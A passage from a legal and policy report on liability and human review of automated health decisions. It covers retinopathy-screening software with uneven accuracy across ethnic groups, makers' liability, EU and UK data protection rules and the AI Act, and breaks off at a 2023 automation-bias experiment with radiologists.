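Three of the products were clearly worse at detecting referable disease as a whole in Black patients than in White patients, although Rudnicka and colleagues describe the products as equitable across ethnic groups. DRISTi missed 9.0% of referable disease in White patients and 16.1% in Black patients, Retmarker missed 12.4% and 19.7%, and OphtAI missed 7.6% and 12.6%. The groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the difference came from patients with mild retinopathy and damage to the macula. The description is fair for the two more advanced stages of retinopathy, where each product's detection rate usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups.

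DRISTi and Retmarker also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so they may have been less likely to flag those patients' images in general. Pigment in the retina can affect the quality of a photograph. The makers might be able to fix part of the problem by changing the threshold at which the software reports disease. EyeArt and NEC varied by less than one percentage point across the three groups, so the gap is not inherent in the technology.

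Smaller trials can't show whether the software works less well for some groups. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports three trials of AEYE-DS, another system that works without a human reader. It detected 92% to 93% of cases of more-than-mild retinopathy, and the first two trials found no significant effect of race or ethnicity. But the percentages in the first trial correspond to 57 patients with the disease, of whom the software missed four, which is too few to compare groups.

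Given these results, a health service that buys one of the three weaker products and uses it in a city with many Black patients would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the extra missed cases.

### Which results still go to a person

Rudnicka and colleagues propose that in England, human graders see every image that the software flags or cannot process. One reason is that hospital eye clinics could not cope with all the false positives. Depending on the product, only 17% to 47% of flagged visits involved referable disease. A grader can also judge how urgent a case is. If a cataract has blocked the view, no software can read the retina from the photograph, and the patient needs an examination. US primary care practices usually have no grader, so the human review is an appointment with a specialist.

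This safeguard depends on the software detecting images it can't read. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the visits that human graders finally judged unreadable, while MONA flagged only about 36%. MONA would have cleared the remaining patients without anyone knowing the condition of their eyes. If the programme also sent a person the images of everyone with poor eyesight, detection of referable disease would rise to between 87% and 99%, depending on the product.

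US insurance laws require a person to be involved in refusals because a refusal harms the patient. In eye screening, the all-clear is the result that can harm the patient, yet software may issue it alone. A patient who gets an all-clear has no reason to ask for a review, much like the English women who never got a breast screening letter. There are still sensible reasons to allow this. A human grader would also miss some disease, the patient will have another test in a year or two, and regulators can measure the software's error rate in advance. England's graders already recheck 10% of the images in which a first grader found no disease, and a programme could do the same with images that software has cleared.

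### The maker's acceptance of liability

It would be odd to blame a clinician for misreading an image that no clinician read. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous systems as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight, "where the autonomous AI creator assumes medical liability". Digital Diagnostics publishes the article on its website.

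Abramoff gave the reason in the American Medical Association's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*. He said doctors are liable for their own medical decisions, but a primary care doctor who uses his system has in effect outsourced the eye examination to it. The company adopted this position early, and also had a commercial reason to do so, because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph would be reluctant to buy a test if they were liable for its mistakes.

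The acceptance has limits. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, reports Abramoff's fuller position that the creator should be liable for harm if the clinic used the device properly and "on label", meaning within the conditions of its authorisation. He holds the clinic responsible for proper use, and clinicians liable when AI only assists them and they can evaluate its output themselves. So if a clinic used IDx-DR with a different camera, or tested someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, the maker could blame the clinic for the error.

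Liability is less clear when everybody follows the label and the software still misses the disease. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss about one case in eight. A doctor who misses something is not negligent if a competent colleague could have missed it too, and a maker could defend an ordinary miss in the same way. The definition leaves unclear whether accepting "medical liability" means paying for every harmful miss, or only for those where the software did worse than it should have.

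The promise is also a statement of principle, not a contract, so a clinic would want it in its own agreement with the maker. Saenz and colleagues note that makers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover losses that its own staff caused. Makers may also buy insurance. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reported that a recently launched autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy carried malpractice and liability insurance. Such coverage makes the promise more credible, because a small company might not be able to pay for a patient's blindness by itself.

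Most medical AI assists a clinician, and its makers' contracts have very different terms. Under a March 2026 contract from Lunit (2026), which sells AI for reading medical images, customers agree that its products are "an adjunct" to diagnosis and promise not to use them to replace or overrule a clinician's judgment. If a radiologist accepts a wrong output, Lunit can cite that clause.

### The American Medical Association's position

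The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has supported Abramoff's view since 2019. Its policy, reprinted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), says that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability", through insurance and in their agreements with users. An employer or insurer that forces doctors to use an AI system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear all the liability. Doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it.

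Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* welcomed the AMA's policy. The policy benefits doctors, who avoid liability, and the company, which can present its acceptance of liability as a professional standard that rivals must meet. But the AMA cannot bind a court or a software maker.

The AMA's other policies are hard to reconcile with autonomous screening. One says that, "with few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI, and defines that person as a physician who could provide the same service without it. Most primary care doctors could not grade retinal images, so they could not be the qualified human for this test. The AMA went further at its 2026 annual meeting. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says that AI should be an assistive tool, "not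 an autonomous decision-maker". Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that clinical tools should work at the direction of the treating physician and be subject to rules on liability. A doctor who orders an eye test and acts on the result might satisfy the requirement for physician direction, but the AMA now seems less comfortable with autonomous systems than it was in 2019.

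### Suing software makers in the United States

If the software maker has promised nothing, a patient must rely on the ordinary law. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Stanford HAI, 2024), by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, summarises a review of 803 court cases. The review found 51 decisions that dealt with physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them unrelated to health care. The claims fell into three groups: defects in software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software in treating patients, and faults in software inside medical devices. The first group is closest to public health systems such as screening registers.

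Guha and Mello describe several obstacles. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states also expect the claimant to show that a safer design was reasonable and that the injury was foreseeable. A patient whose retinopathy went undetected would have to explain how the maker should have built the model differently, usually without being able to see how it works. Foreseeability is even harder to prove when a model performs well for some groups and badly for others, although a published comparison like the London one could help.

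Another obstacle is preemption, which also defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts many injury claims over devices approved through the FDA's most demanding process. The FDA authorized IDx-DR through a different process, for new devices of low to moderate risk, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that process gives a maker the same protection.

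The maker's licence can also defeat a claim. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Liston Black, Iliadis and colleagues) cites *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which concerned software for preventing heart disease. The licence said that the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. The patient had not negotiated the licence, yet it determined whom he or his family could sue. The same reasoning should make it harder for the maker of an autonomous system to deny a duty, because that maker sells the diagnosis itself.

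Suing the doctor may not work either. Saenz and colleagues expect judges and juries to side with a doctor who followed a rigorously validated autonomous system. Legal scholars devised eight scenarios, and the doctor risked liability in only two, when rejecting correct, standard advice and when following wrong advice that departed from standard care. Mock jurors often excused the doctor even in the second. If courts side with the doctor and the maker has disclaimed responsibility, the patient may be unable to recover damages from anyone.

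Courts have so far decided few cases on medical AI, as Liston Black and colleagues acknowledge, but they may be growing more willing to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided in May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot app. It treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. A maker of eye-screening software could argue that its output is information, but the complaint would be about a faulty test, not an opinion.

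### US device rules and software that a clinician can check

US device law also takes account of whether a person can review the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device at all, so its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
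- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Retinal software fails the first condition, so it remains a device subject to FDA review even if an ophthalmologist checks every image. A program that compares a patient's blood results with published guidelines and shows the basis for its recommendations could qualify for the exemption.

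In its guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, the FDA expects makers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its recommendations. Before the revision, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

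The last condition requires the software to let a professional review its reasoning, but it does not require anyone to do the review. A tool can therefore escape regulation because a busy doctor could check its reasoning, even if the doctor rarely does. Canada similarly gave ArriveCAN credit for having border officers who could check its results. If the doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the explanation on the screen will help the maker argue that the doctor should have noticed the error.

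The Act separately excludes software for administering a health care facility, including software that determines eligibility for benefits. The FDA therefore does not test most programs that send invitations or end someone's coverage, although their errors can also harm people's health.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled some questions by legislation that US courts are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

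Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or on a remote server, and whether it is AI or a simple rule-based program. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

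If claimants present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court will also be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations the court must presume that part of the claimant's case is true, although the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
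| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

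The last presumption will probably matter most for machine learning. US claimants struggle because they can't see inside a model, but under the directive that difficulty can help a claimant. The second presumption may become useful too, since AI medical devices must comply with both EU device law and the EU AI Act.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person did not use professionally. If one of these occurs, the maker must also pay for financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not make the maker liable under the directive.

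### A missed eye disease and a mistaken quarantine

Suppose a clinic in Belgium buys a new screening product in 2027. The product clears a patient who has proliferative retinopathy, and she loses the sight in one eye before her next test. Her loss of sight is a bodily injury, so the directive applies.

She would still have to prove that the product was defective. These products are known to miss some disease, so a single miss does not prove that hers was unsafe. Her case would be stronger if the maker's validation data showed that the product was less accurate than advertised, or performed much worse for patients like her. She could ask the court to order disclosure of those data. If the product had cleared a plainly unreadable image, she might argue that this was an obvious malfunction. She would also need to show that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. Proving causation was the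 main difficulty for the English breast screening patients, though the presumptions could help her.

The maker could not avoid liability by blaming a clinician, because the directive does not reduce a maker's liability to the injured person when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A contract cannot exclude that liability either, so a clause like Lunit's would not work as a disclaimer against the patient. It might still affect how a court thinks people should use the product, and therefore what safety they can expect. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* notes that EU law does not directly tie the extent of liability to a system's autonomy, although the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the degree of autonomy should matter. The maker of an assistive product could therefore owe a patient as much as the maker of an autonomous one.

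Someone who loses two weeks to a mistaken quarantine order would probably get no compensation under the directive. It doesn't cover lost wages, a cancelled trip or time away from a child unless they follow from an injury. A person who developed a recognised psychiatric illness in confinement might qualify. ArriveCAN stored a false value about each affected traveller, but a wrong entry in a government's database is unlikely to count as corruption of the traveller's own data. The directive also requires that the product was supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, and a government that built the app itself might argue that it wasn't.

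If software wrongly reduced a disabled person's home care hours, the harm could be a bodily injury, such as severe bedsores, or only a financial loss, such as what their family paid for a private carer in the meantime.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People with losses of the second kind have to claim under national law, which usually requires them to prove that someone was at fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's output. The proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, and it could have applied to the body deploying a system as well as to its maker.

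In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants therefore still depend on each country's rules on access to evidence and proof of fault. The proposal probably would not have helped people wrongly quarantined by programs like ArriveCAN or Israel's phone tracking, because it covered only AI and those programs followed fixed rules.

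## European and British law on decisions made without a human

The EU's product liability rules will rarely help someone who loses wages to a mistaken quarantine order, but its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), might. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, and it lets people claim compensation if a breach of its rules harms them. The EU's AI Act adds duties for software makers and the bodies that use their software, though most of the relevant ones do not apply yet. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened the rule on automated decisions in 2025.

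To see how these laws fit together, suppose a health agency in an EU country buys a program that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be infectious. Trained on past cases, the program uses a person's age, test results, vaccinations and recent contacts. It drafts a ten-day isolation order for anyone who scores 70 or more, and an officer issues the order by clicking "confirm". The officer sees a name and a score but not the data behind the score. The officer handles 600 drafts in an eight-hour shift, one every 48 seconds, and almost never rejects any.

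### Whether the officer's click counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people who have never invoked it. A public health agency would therefore break the law by issuing a prohibited automated order, even if no one objected to it.

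The prohibition applies if three conditions are met:

- There is a decision. The CJEU reads this word broadly, and it can include a calculated probability.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. An isolation order clearly does. A text message that only advises someone to stay at home might, if people reasonably believe they will be fined for ignoring it.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. It makes no difference whether the software is AI or a short list of rules.

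The agency would contest the third condition, because an officer confirms every order. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the intervention must also involve real reflection and not be "merely apparent". The officer in the example may have the authority to reject a draft, but has no information that would justify doing so. A court would probably treat these orders as solely automated.

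The low rejection rate alone does not prove this, because a careful officer would also confirm nearly every draft if the score were very accurate. The agency would need to show what its officers saw, how long they took and why they rejected some drafts. Canada's Privacy Commissioner wanted a similar record for ArriveCAN.

The test in Article 22 also applies to the particular decision that affected the person. If an EU country had run ArriveCAN, the false quarantine notices would probably have counted as solely automated, even though border officers had examined each traveller.

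### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

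The CJEU rejected this argument and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

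In the example, this reasoning could make the officer's click irrelevant, because if officers draw strongly on the score, the automated decision has already happened by the time a draft reaches them. The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, points out that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. An agency whose officers often disagreed with the score would be in a better legal position.

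The ruling also affects who must comply with Article 22. A company that calculates scores from data it controls and sends them to the agency, as SCHUFA did for banks, must comply itself. If the agency runs the program on its own computers with its own data, the agency is usually the only "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A court might then limit the ruling to cases where one organisation calculates the score and another uses it, since an agency that does both can obtain the information needed to explain the score. That would be odd, because an agency could weaken people's protection by calculating the scores itself. The agency would still have to show that its officers' review was meaningful.

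### The extra rule for health data

Article 22 has three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Only the second exception could realistically apply to an isolation order.

The program also uses test results and vaccination records, which are health data. Under Article 22(4), even a decision that falls within one of the exceptions can be based on health data only if the person has given explicit consent to the use of the data, or if the use is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, on the basis of a law that is proportionate and protects people's rights.

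Health agencies normally rely on a different provision of the GDPR, Article 9(2)(i). It lets them use health data for public health purposes, such as protecting people from serious cross-border threats, again on the basis of a law. But Article 22(4) does not include this ground, or the separate one for providing health care, among those that permit automated decisions using health data. An agency relying on Article 9(2)(i) can therefore lawfully hold a person's test result and let an officer use it to decide on isolation, but may not let software make that decision alone.

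Consent will not solve the problem for people who face compulsory isolation, because it must be freely given and they have little choice. It suits eye screening better, where a clinic could ask patients to let software read their photographs, provided that those who refuse can have a human reader.

The agency therefore needs a law that authorises its automated decisions. A parliament could pass one, since controlling an epidemic is surely a substantial public interest, but a general power to collect health data would probably not be enough. According to the CJEU, such a law must require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce and correct errors, and protection against discrimination. It must also let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision.

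All of this can happen after the order takes effect, so Article 22 requires meaningful review beforehand only where no exception applies, and a parliament can replace it with review on request. Israel's parliament made much the same choice for the country's phone tracking. Article 23 of the GDPR also allows national laws to restrict people's rights, including those under Article 22, for reasons such as public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

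### The right to an explanation

Someone who receives an automated isolation order will want to know why. The main ruling on explaining automated decisions is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and said trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

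The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not satisfy the rule. The court suggested that, for a score like hers, the firm might only need to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

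The health agency might therefore write to someone, "Your score was 78, mainly because you spent an evening with an infected person two days ago. If you had met six days ago, it would have been 64, and we would not have issued an order." A person who had not met anyone that evening would know what to dispute. The agency cannot send such a letter if the software maker has not told it how the score works, so the purchase contract would need to require the maker to disclose this.

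The GDPR gives an organisation up to a month to answer a request for an explanation, so a ten-day isolation order can expire before the answer arrives. The agency must also give people some information about automated decisions without being asked, but this information can be general. For a short order, the explanation would have to come with the order to be much use.

The right to an explanation is also certain to apply only to decisions covered by Article 22. If the officers reviewed each case properly, the person might have a weaker claim to an explanation of the score, even though the score still influenced the officers.

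### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. This covers material damage, such as lost wages, and non-material damage, which can include distress, making Article 82 broader than the EU's new product liability directive. Article 82 also applies to public bodies.

The CJEU held in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them, but the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In another case that year, about a German health insurance body, the court held that the controller is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. Many claims have concerned lost, stolen or leaked data. ACA-Europe (2026), an association of administrative courts, reports one that reached Denmark's Supreme Court after the theft of a laptop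 with data on about 20,000 residents of a local authority. Courts have had fewer chances to decide what compensation a person should get for an unlawful automated decision.

Suppose no law authorises the agency's system, and it isolates two people who each lose €1,200 in wages. One was isolated because the program attributed another person's positive test to her. An officer who looked at her file would have noticed the error, so the lack of review caused her loss. The other had tested positive himself, and any officer would have isolated him. The agency broke Article 22 in his case too, but he would have lost the wages anyway. He might claim for distress at having no human consider his case, but he would have to prove that distress.

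Many real cases would fall between these two. The claimant would have to show what a careful officer would have decided.

If parliament had authorised the system and the agency had followed the law, the agency would not have breached Article 22. The woman could still argue that the agency broke the GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate. Someone whose data were all correct, but who scored 75 and turned out to be healthy, would probably have no claim under the GDPR, because the threshold of 70 was a policy choice, like Utah's cut-off for antibodies.

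### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposes the change, says in its position paper (EDRi, 2026) that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

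The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It now has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 stays as it is unless those talks produce a new law.

### Which public health systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems as products and imposes duties on the organisations that use them. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. ArriveCAN and Israel's phone tracking would therefore fall outside it, as would most of the software behind the English screening programme. The Act covers the isolation score because it was trained on past cases.

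Health agencies' strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess.

| Public health use of AI | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies for publicly funded care, or reducing or ending it | Yes | Annex III lists eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including health care |
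| Ranking emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Yes | Annex III lists both |
| Assessing whether a traveller poses a health risk | Yes | Annex III lists this under migration and border control |
| Deciding which residents must isolate | Not as such | No entry in Annex III describes it |
| Choosing whom to invite to screening | Unclear | It depends on whether an invitation counts as a decision about eligibility |
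| Reading retinal photographs for signs of disease | Usually | The software is a medical device that normally needs outside assessment |

Quarantine tools are thus only partly covered. An AI system that assessed arriving travellers would be high-risk, but the same system probably would not be if the agency used it on people who had never left the country, even though they could lose just as much liberty. An isolation order is hardly a "benefit" or "service", so the entry on eligibility does not fit. If a judge makes the order, the entry on AI that helps courts research and apply the law might cover the score.

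The agency's score could also be high-risk as a medical device. EU device law covers software intended to diagnose or predict disease in individuals, and estimating whether someone is infectious comes close to doing this. The maker might argue that its program manages an outbreak and has no medical purpose. The outcome would depend heavily on how the maker describes the product.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas the annex already lists. Isolating residents does not clearly fall within any of them, so covering it might require new legislation.

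A maker can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes evaluating their health. A system that scores each traveller would therefore stay high-risk even if an officer made every final decision.

### Overseeing a system and reviewing each decision

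Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Makers must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires deploying bodies to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deploying bodies must tell people if the system makes or assists decisions about them.

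Neither article requires someone to examine every output before it takes effect. Overseers must be able to reject any individual result, but general supervision would otherwise be enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human review before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for health decisions, which suggests that the drafters chose not to require prior review for them.

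If the agency used its score on travellers, the AI Act would not require an officer to confirm each order, but the GDPR would still require meaningful review unless a law authorised automated orders. An agency that reviewed every order carefully would satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR but could break the AI Act by ignoring signs that the scores were becoming less reliable. Each duty addresses errors that the other can miss. A reviewer checking individual files can correct a misattributed test that a supervisor would not notice in the averages, but may not notice that the program has started to score everyone from one town too high.

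Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of adverse decisions that a deploying body bases on an Annex III system, even if a person was properly involved. Someone isolated at the border could ask what part the score played in the officer's decision, which fills some of the gap left by the GDPR. The Act does not create a right to compensation, although a breach might help a claimant prove fault under national law.

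### The later start dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not rewrite Article 14 or Article 26.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
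| New systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | From the change |
| Older systems for public authorities whose design does not change | 2 August 2030 |

If the agency started using its score on travellers in September 2026 and the maker did not redesign it, neither would have to meet these duties for almost four years. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the grace period covers every unit of the same type and model, so a maker that sold one copy before the deadline could sell the unchanged product to other agencies afterwards. The amending regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right depends on the high-risk classification and probably has little effect before December 2027.

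The European Union also no longer requires organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understand it sufficiently, only to take measures that support their learning. Where product law already gives equal protection, the Commission can now limit the duties in several articles, including Article 14, for medical devices and some other products. It cannot limit a deploying body's duties under Article 26 in this way.

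The GDPR already applies, so until at least the end of 2027 it is the main EU law on whether a person must be involved in a decision.

### National rules in Italy, France and Germany

Some countries go further than the GDPR and reserve certain decisions for people. Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but a medical professional must always make the decision. In public administration too, AI may only support decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for them.

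An Italian agency therefore could not isolate people on the basis of the score alone. If isolation counts as prevention, a doctor might have to make the decision. But the law does not specify how much time or information the decision-maker must have, so the agency could claim that one click every 48 seconds was a human decision. The officer would then be responsible for 600 orders a day without being able to check them. The rule on sole responsibility probably does not prevent a wrongly isolated person from suing the agency, but it could help a software maker argue that the user is at fault. The law covers AI, so it would not apply to a simple rule-based program.

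France's best-known provision is the "human guarantee" in its bioethics law of August 2021. It covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from large amounts of data. A health professional who uses one must make sure the patient knows about it and is told the resulting interpretation. The professional must have access to the patient's data and the results, and the maker must make sure users can understand how the device works. Despite its name, the provision does not expressly require a person to approve each result. Professionals get the information they would need to disagree with the software, but the provision does not oblige them to consider whether its results are right.

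France's data protection statute would do more to prevent automated isolation orders. It allows public bodies to use software alone to make some decisions about individuals, but not if the software uses sensitive data such as health data. When the Constitutional Council reviewed this rule in 2018, it added that authorities may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without human control. A French agency could automate a decision based only on a person's income, but would need an official to decide on isolation.

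Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, software, whether or not it uses AI, may issue an official decision without human involvement only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. Deciding whether to isolate someone, where and for how long usually involves discretion, so a person would have to decide. This test also makes the reason for human involvement clearer, because the official has a choice to make that the software cannot lawfully make. If parliament removed the discretion by requiring everyone with a positive test to isolate for ten days, it could authorise automatic orders, subject to the GDPR.

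### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain moved away from the general prohibition when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to the solicitor Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

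An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it, so the normal safeguard is now review on request.

The old approach largely survives for health data and other sensitive information. Software may not make a significant decision alone if the decision relies even partly on such data, unless the person has given explicit consent or two conditions are met. The decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the data must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. As in the EU, the separate public health ground is not enough. Slaughter and May, a law firm, describes the rules as more relaxed for decisions that do not use sensitive data and more onerous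 for those that do.

Public health bodies will therefore gain less from the Act than banks or shops. Software could use someone's income to decide whether they qualify for help with prescription charges, but the stricter rules would apply if it also used their diagnosis. Those rules would also apply to the isolation score.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which allows the government to clarify the test but also to lower it without a new Act.

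On 31 March 2026, the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its draft guidance on the new rules. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was due in the summer. The draft defines "decision" broadly, according to another law firm, Wiggin, so an agency could not easily avoid the rules by calling its score a recommendation. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, the ICO's approach to recruitment software requires that a person be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

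By that standard, an officer who reviews an isolation order only after someone complains does not make the original decision a human one. The officer in the example acts in time and may have the authority, but can have little influence on the decision without seeing the data. The ICO's (2026) draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

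In England and Wales, public health law already requires a human decision for most individual isolation orders. Under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, a magistrate can order someone into isolation only if satisfied that the person may be infected and could infect others. Ministers can bypass this step for a whole population by making regulations, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The English regulations of September 2020 required people to isolate if an official contact tracer notified them, but expressly excluded automatic alerts from the NHS COVID-19 app, so people who ignored those alerts did not break the law. The government did not learn from the app who had been alerted, so officials could hardly have enforced a duty based on it.

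## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch automated errors

Laws that require a human decision-maker assume this person will often notice when the software is wrong. Researchers test the assumption by giving professionals automated advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and recording how often they follow it. Most participants are doctors who read scans or diagnose written cases. None of the experiments below involved quarantine orders or screening lists, though one tested people who help families claim public benefits.

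### The 2023 mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

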